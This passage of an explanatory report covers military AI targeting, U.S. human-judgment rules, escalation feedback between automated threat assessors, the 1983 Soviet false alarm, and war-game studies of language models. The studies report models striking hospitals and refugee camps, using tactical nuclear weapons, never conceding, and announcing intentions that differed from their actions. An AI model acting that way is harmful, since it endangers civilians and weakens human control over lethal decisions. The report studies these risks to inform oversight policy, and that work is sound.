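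On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed on September 3, apparently without the Pentagon publishing a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Its central requirement, for human judgment, is in some doubt. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement, but news coverage in July still described it as existing policy.

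Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whatever weapon they use. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Governments generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

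This duty therefore depends on the time available, and it demands more checking for a building than for an incoming missile. Whether a shortage of time counts as a circumstance is less clear when the attacker created it by choosing 1,000 targets for one day. If it did, a commander could weaken the duty just by adding targets. Software that finds a building's website in seconds makes more checks feasible, so better tools should raise the standard of care.

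A person may have to check several assessments for each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces using AI to help choose targets, decide how much force an attack needs and judge the likely civilian harm. An officer may have time to confirm that a building is a barracks but not to ask how the software estimated the number of people living next door.

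On September 16, 2026, witnesses at a hearing on AI and human rights (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026) told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Several came from organisations that campaign for tighter limits, such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The arithmetic of 6,000 plans supports their warning about volume. The cadets' results suggest more reason for hope about single decisions, since trained people rejected most of the wrong advice when they could see the evidence.

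Congress has considered stricter rules. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June a Senate committee approved provisions that emphasise human judgment and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) describes a House bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. Because of the word "or", approval alone would apparently be enough, however little time the officer had.

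The same bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. This is closer to an independent check, but a non-AI source can contain the same error as the machine. The database that listed the school at Minab as a military site depended heavily on manual entry, so a commander could have used it as the non-AI source and found the same wrong label.

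## What happens when both sides act on machine assessments?

The building at Minab was a school regardless of what the attacker's database listed. An opposing armed force is harder to assess because it watches the assessor and reacts. If one country's computer rates an attack as more likely and the country puts its forces on alert, the other country's sensors detect the alert and its computer counts it as evidence of hostility.

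### How precautions become evidence

Suppose North and South each have a computer that estimates the chance that the other is about to attack. Neither country plans to attack. Both estimates start at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Each computer treats a new alert by the other side as five times as likely before an attack as in ordinary times, so every alert multiplies the odds by five. Then a fault in North's radar produces a false contact, which multiplies the odds in North's computer by three.

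| Event | North's estimate that South will attack | South's estimate that North will attack |
|---|---|---|
| North's radar shows a false contact | 2.9% | 1% |
| North disperses its aircraft | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| South disperses its aircraft | 13% | 4.8% |
| North moves its missile launchers out of their bases | 13% | 20% |
| South moves its launchers | 43% | 20% |
| North tells its missile crews to prepare for launch | 43% | 56% |
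| South does the same | 79% | 56% |

A careful officer might approve each of these steps as a precaution, yet North's computer ends up rating an attack as 79 percent likely when the only error was one weak radar contact.

The calculation is wrong because South's alerts were responses to North's. If a peaceful South would match 90 percent of North's alerts, and a South that planned to attack would match all of them, each matching alert multiplies the odds of a planned attack by only 1.1. After three matching alerts, North's estimate should be 4 percent. To make this correction, North's computer needs a record of what North's own forces have just done and a model of how South responds. Even a wrong estimate creates real danger at this stage, because a government whose computer rates an attack as 56 percent likely may strike first, and the attack North predicted would then happen despite the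 faulty calculation.

Speed matters because errors take time to find. If each side needs six hours to detect an alert and respond, the six alerts take a day and a half, long enough for a technician to find the radar fault or an ambassador to ask what is going on. If only North automates its responses, the sequence takes about 18 hours. If both sides respond to each alert within ten seconds, all six alerts take at most a minute.

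Either side can also stop the escalation by doing nothing. If North had ignored South's first alert, the estimates would have stayed at 13 and 4.8 percent. In autumn 1983, the US general Leonard Perroots chose not to react to warnings that the Soviet Union had gone on high nuclear alert, according to The Conversation.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Lawless and colleagues are most concerned about an AI that determines the context of a nuclear confrontation with no people in the loop. Their example is the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recall in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that it came at a tense time, when the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise.

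Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that the message on the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

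Petrov had context that the software apparently did not use. He told The Washington Post that people don't start a war with only five missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. He knew from experience that the warning system was patchy, and another group of specialists told him they had registered no missiles. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so clearly. He telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction, then waited 23 minutes before he could be sure nothing had hit.

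The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose only 2 percent of real attacks would begin with so few, but 80 percent of false alarms would show so few. The count would then divide the odds of an attack by 40, whatever confidence level the software assigned to each launch. In data fusion terms, the system had made an error about objects, and Petrov caught it by asking what situation those objects could belong to.

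The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) disputes the popular account in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war. That account assumes that Soviet forces would have launched on the satellites' warning, but the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after detecting nuclear explosions on its own territory. The alarm also went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed it.

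Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a further barrier. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership had issued a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels. Petrov's call may have prevented this command, in the view of Chatham House, a London research institute. The command would not have launched anything, but if US intelligence had detected it, the Americans might have gone on alert in turn, as in the example of North and South.

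Accounts differ on how well the higher command centres would have checked the alarm. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. Petrov thought that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack. According to Lawless and colleagues, the officer who took his call passed on the message without asking for an explanation. Three layers of command add little protection if each repeats the report from the layer below.

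Petrov's case is weak evidence about human judgement in general. By the usual statistical standard, one correct decision is compatible with any true success rate above 5 percent. People also remember the case because Petrov was right, and he put his odds of being right at 50-50. He believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. The case does show that a highly confident automated warning can be wrong, and that a person with other information and some time can catch the mistake.

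His reasoning would not have worked on every false alarm. On November 9, 1979, someone mistakenly loaded military exercise tapes into a US warning computer. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour, according to a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive. An exercise presumably simulates a plausible attack, so the number of missiles would not have looked odd. Somebody had to compare the warning with data from sensors the tapes had not affected to expose the error.

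### Language models in crisis games

Nobody can safely test how two automated systems would behave in a real crisis, so researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models act as the leaders of invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Newer studies use later models and measure more.

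Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models choose unlawful targets. In each of 90 games, one model played six nations in an air conflict for 14 turns, choosing three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 chose at least one of these in 67 percent of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 17 percent. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per game, or about 1.4 percent of the 252 actions it chose, so an error that is rare in single decisions can still occur in most games. The expected civilian harm per strike, counting both civilian and dual-use targets, rose by about two thirds between the early and late turns.

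In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states against each other in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Neither side ever chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

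Payne also built in accidents. In 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level moves, the program replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew this was unintended. The opponent had to treat the result as possibly deliberate, much as South has to interpret North's alerts. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of these the program had replaced a less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2.

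GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that time pressure may not explain the whole difference, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that isolates the effect of communication. In 320 games, agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. With two agents and no messages, 65 percent of games ended in war. The share rose to 81 percent with three agents and to 100 percent when two agents knew which round would be the last. It fell to 42.5 percent when two agents could exchange public messages.

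The messages can hardly explain that fall, because nearly all the wars began in the first round, before either agent had received a message from the other. The agents were apparently more likely to wait because their decisions took the available channel into account, or because the instructions mentioned one.

The largest study found much less use of nuclear weapons than Payne did. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 written scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together made up from 8 percent of the answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

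Part of the gap comes from comparing a rate per decision with a rate per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap may come from the rules. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and kept no score.

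### How far the games carry over to real command

The rates in these games are poor predictions of what would happen in a war. The researchers wrote the lists of options, and some of the rules reward attack. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so their study cannot show whether the models threaten nuclear force more readily than officials would. They point out that a deployed system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the model alone. Newer models have replaced most of those tested.

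Comparisons within a game are more useful because the rules stay the same. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Two staff officers who put the same question to the same model could therefore receive very different advice. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

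Language models are more likely to influence the reports and options that reach a commander than to order a nuclear strike, which no government proposes to let them do. Maven already uses a language model, and companies are building, testing or selling agents based on such models to combine battlefield data, according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). We can learn little about this role from most of the games, because the players receive an accurate record of what the other side did. In a real crisis, people and software would first have to work out whether the other side had done anything.

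### Can better assessment prevent a panic?

Faster and more accurate assessment could also prevent the feedback. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defense secretary whom Drinkall quotes, argues that AI can improve the quality and accuracy of commanders' decisions as well as their speed. Suppose North has a second, independent sensor that would detect 90 percent of real attacks, and the sensor detects nothing. North's estimate then falls from 2.9 to 0.3 percent, and its aircraft stay where they are. A country without that sensor might assume for hours that an attack was real.

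This argument is sound as long as the government spends the time it gains waiting. Whether it can risk waiting depends mainly on whether its weapons would survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders could therefore wait for proof of an attack, even though their warning system gave them little time to decide.

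Better assessment can take away that security if it helps an attacker find the launchers. If only 5 percent of them survived, the defender could destroy about 27 targets and would have more reason to launch early. The same software could therefore calm a crisis by identifying a false alarm or make one more dangerous by tracking the other side's missiles.

### Human control, hotlines and delays

Jensen and colleagues reported in August 2026 that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This restraint has some precedent. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a system that would order retaliation automatically if the leadership had been destroyed, but the idea lacked support and, according to Podvig, the system never operated in that mode.

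The pledges cover the decision but not the assessment behind it. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use once Russia receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. A president could personally decide to use nuclear weapons and still depend entirely on a computer's classification. Podvig thinks that Russia's actual procedures have probably changed little and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

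A hotline lets one side explain an alert before the other responds to it. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. But an attacker can also send reassuring messages. If a peaceful North would always call to say that its alert was a mistake, and an attacking North would do so half the time, a call should only halve South's estimate of the odds of an attack. North would do better to offer something that South can check, such as the radar recording or the return of its aircraft to base.

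The two sides could also agree to wait before matching each other's alerts. With a delay of 30 minutes, the six alerts in the example would take at least two and a half hours, and an alarm like the one in 1983 would prove false before the first response. A ship could still defend itself against an incoming missile, because the delay would apply only to raising the alert level. Countries whose weapons are likely to survive an attack could accept such a delay more easily than those that fear losing theirs.

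Compliance would be easier to verify than a promise about software, because satellites can detect aircraft that leave their bases too early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.
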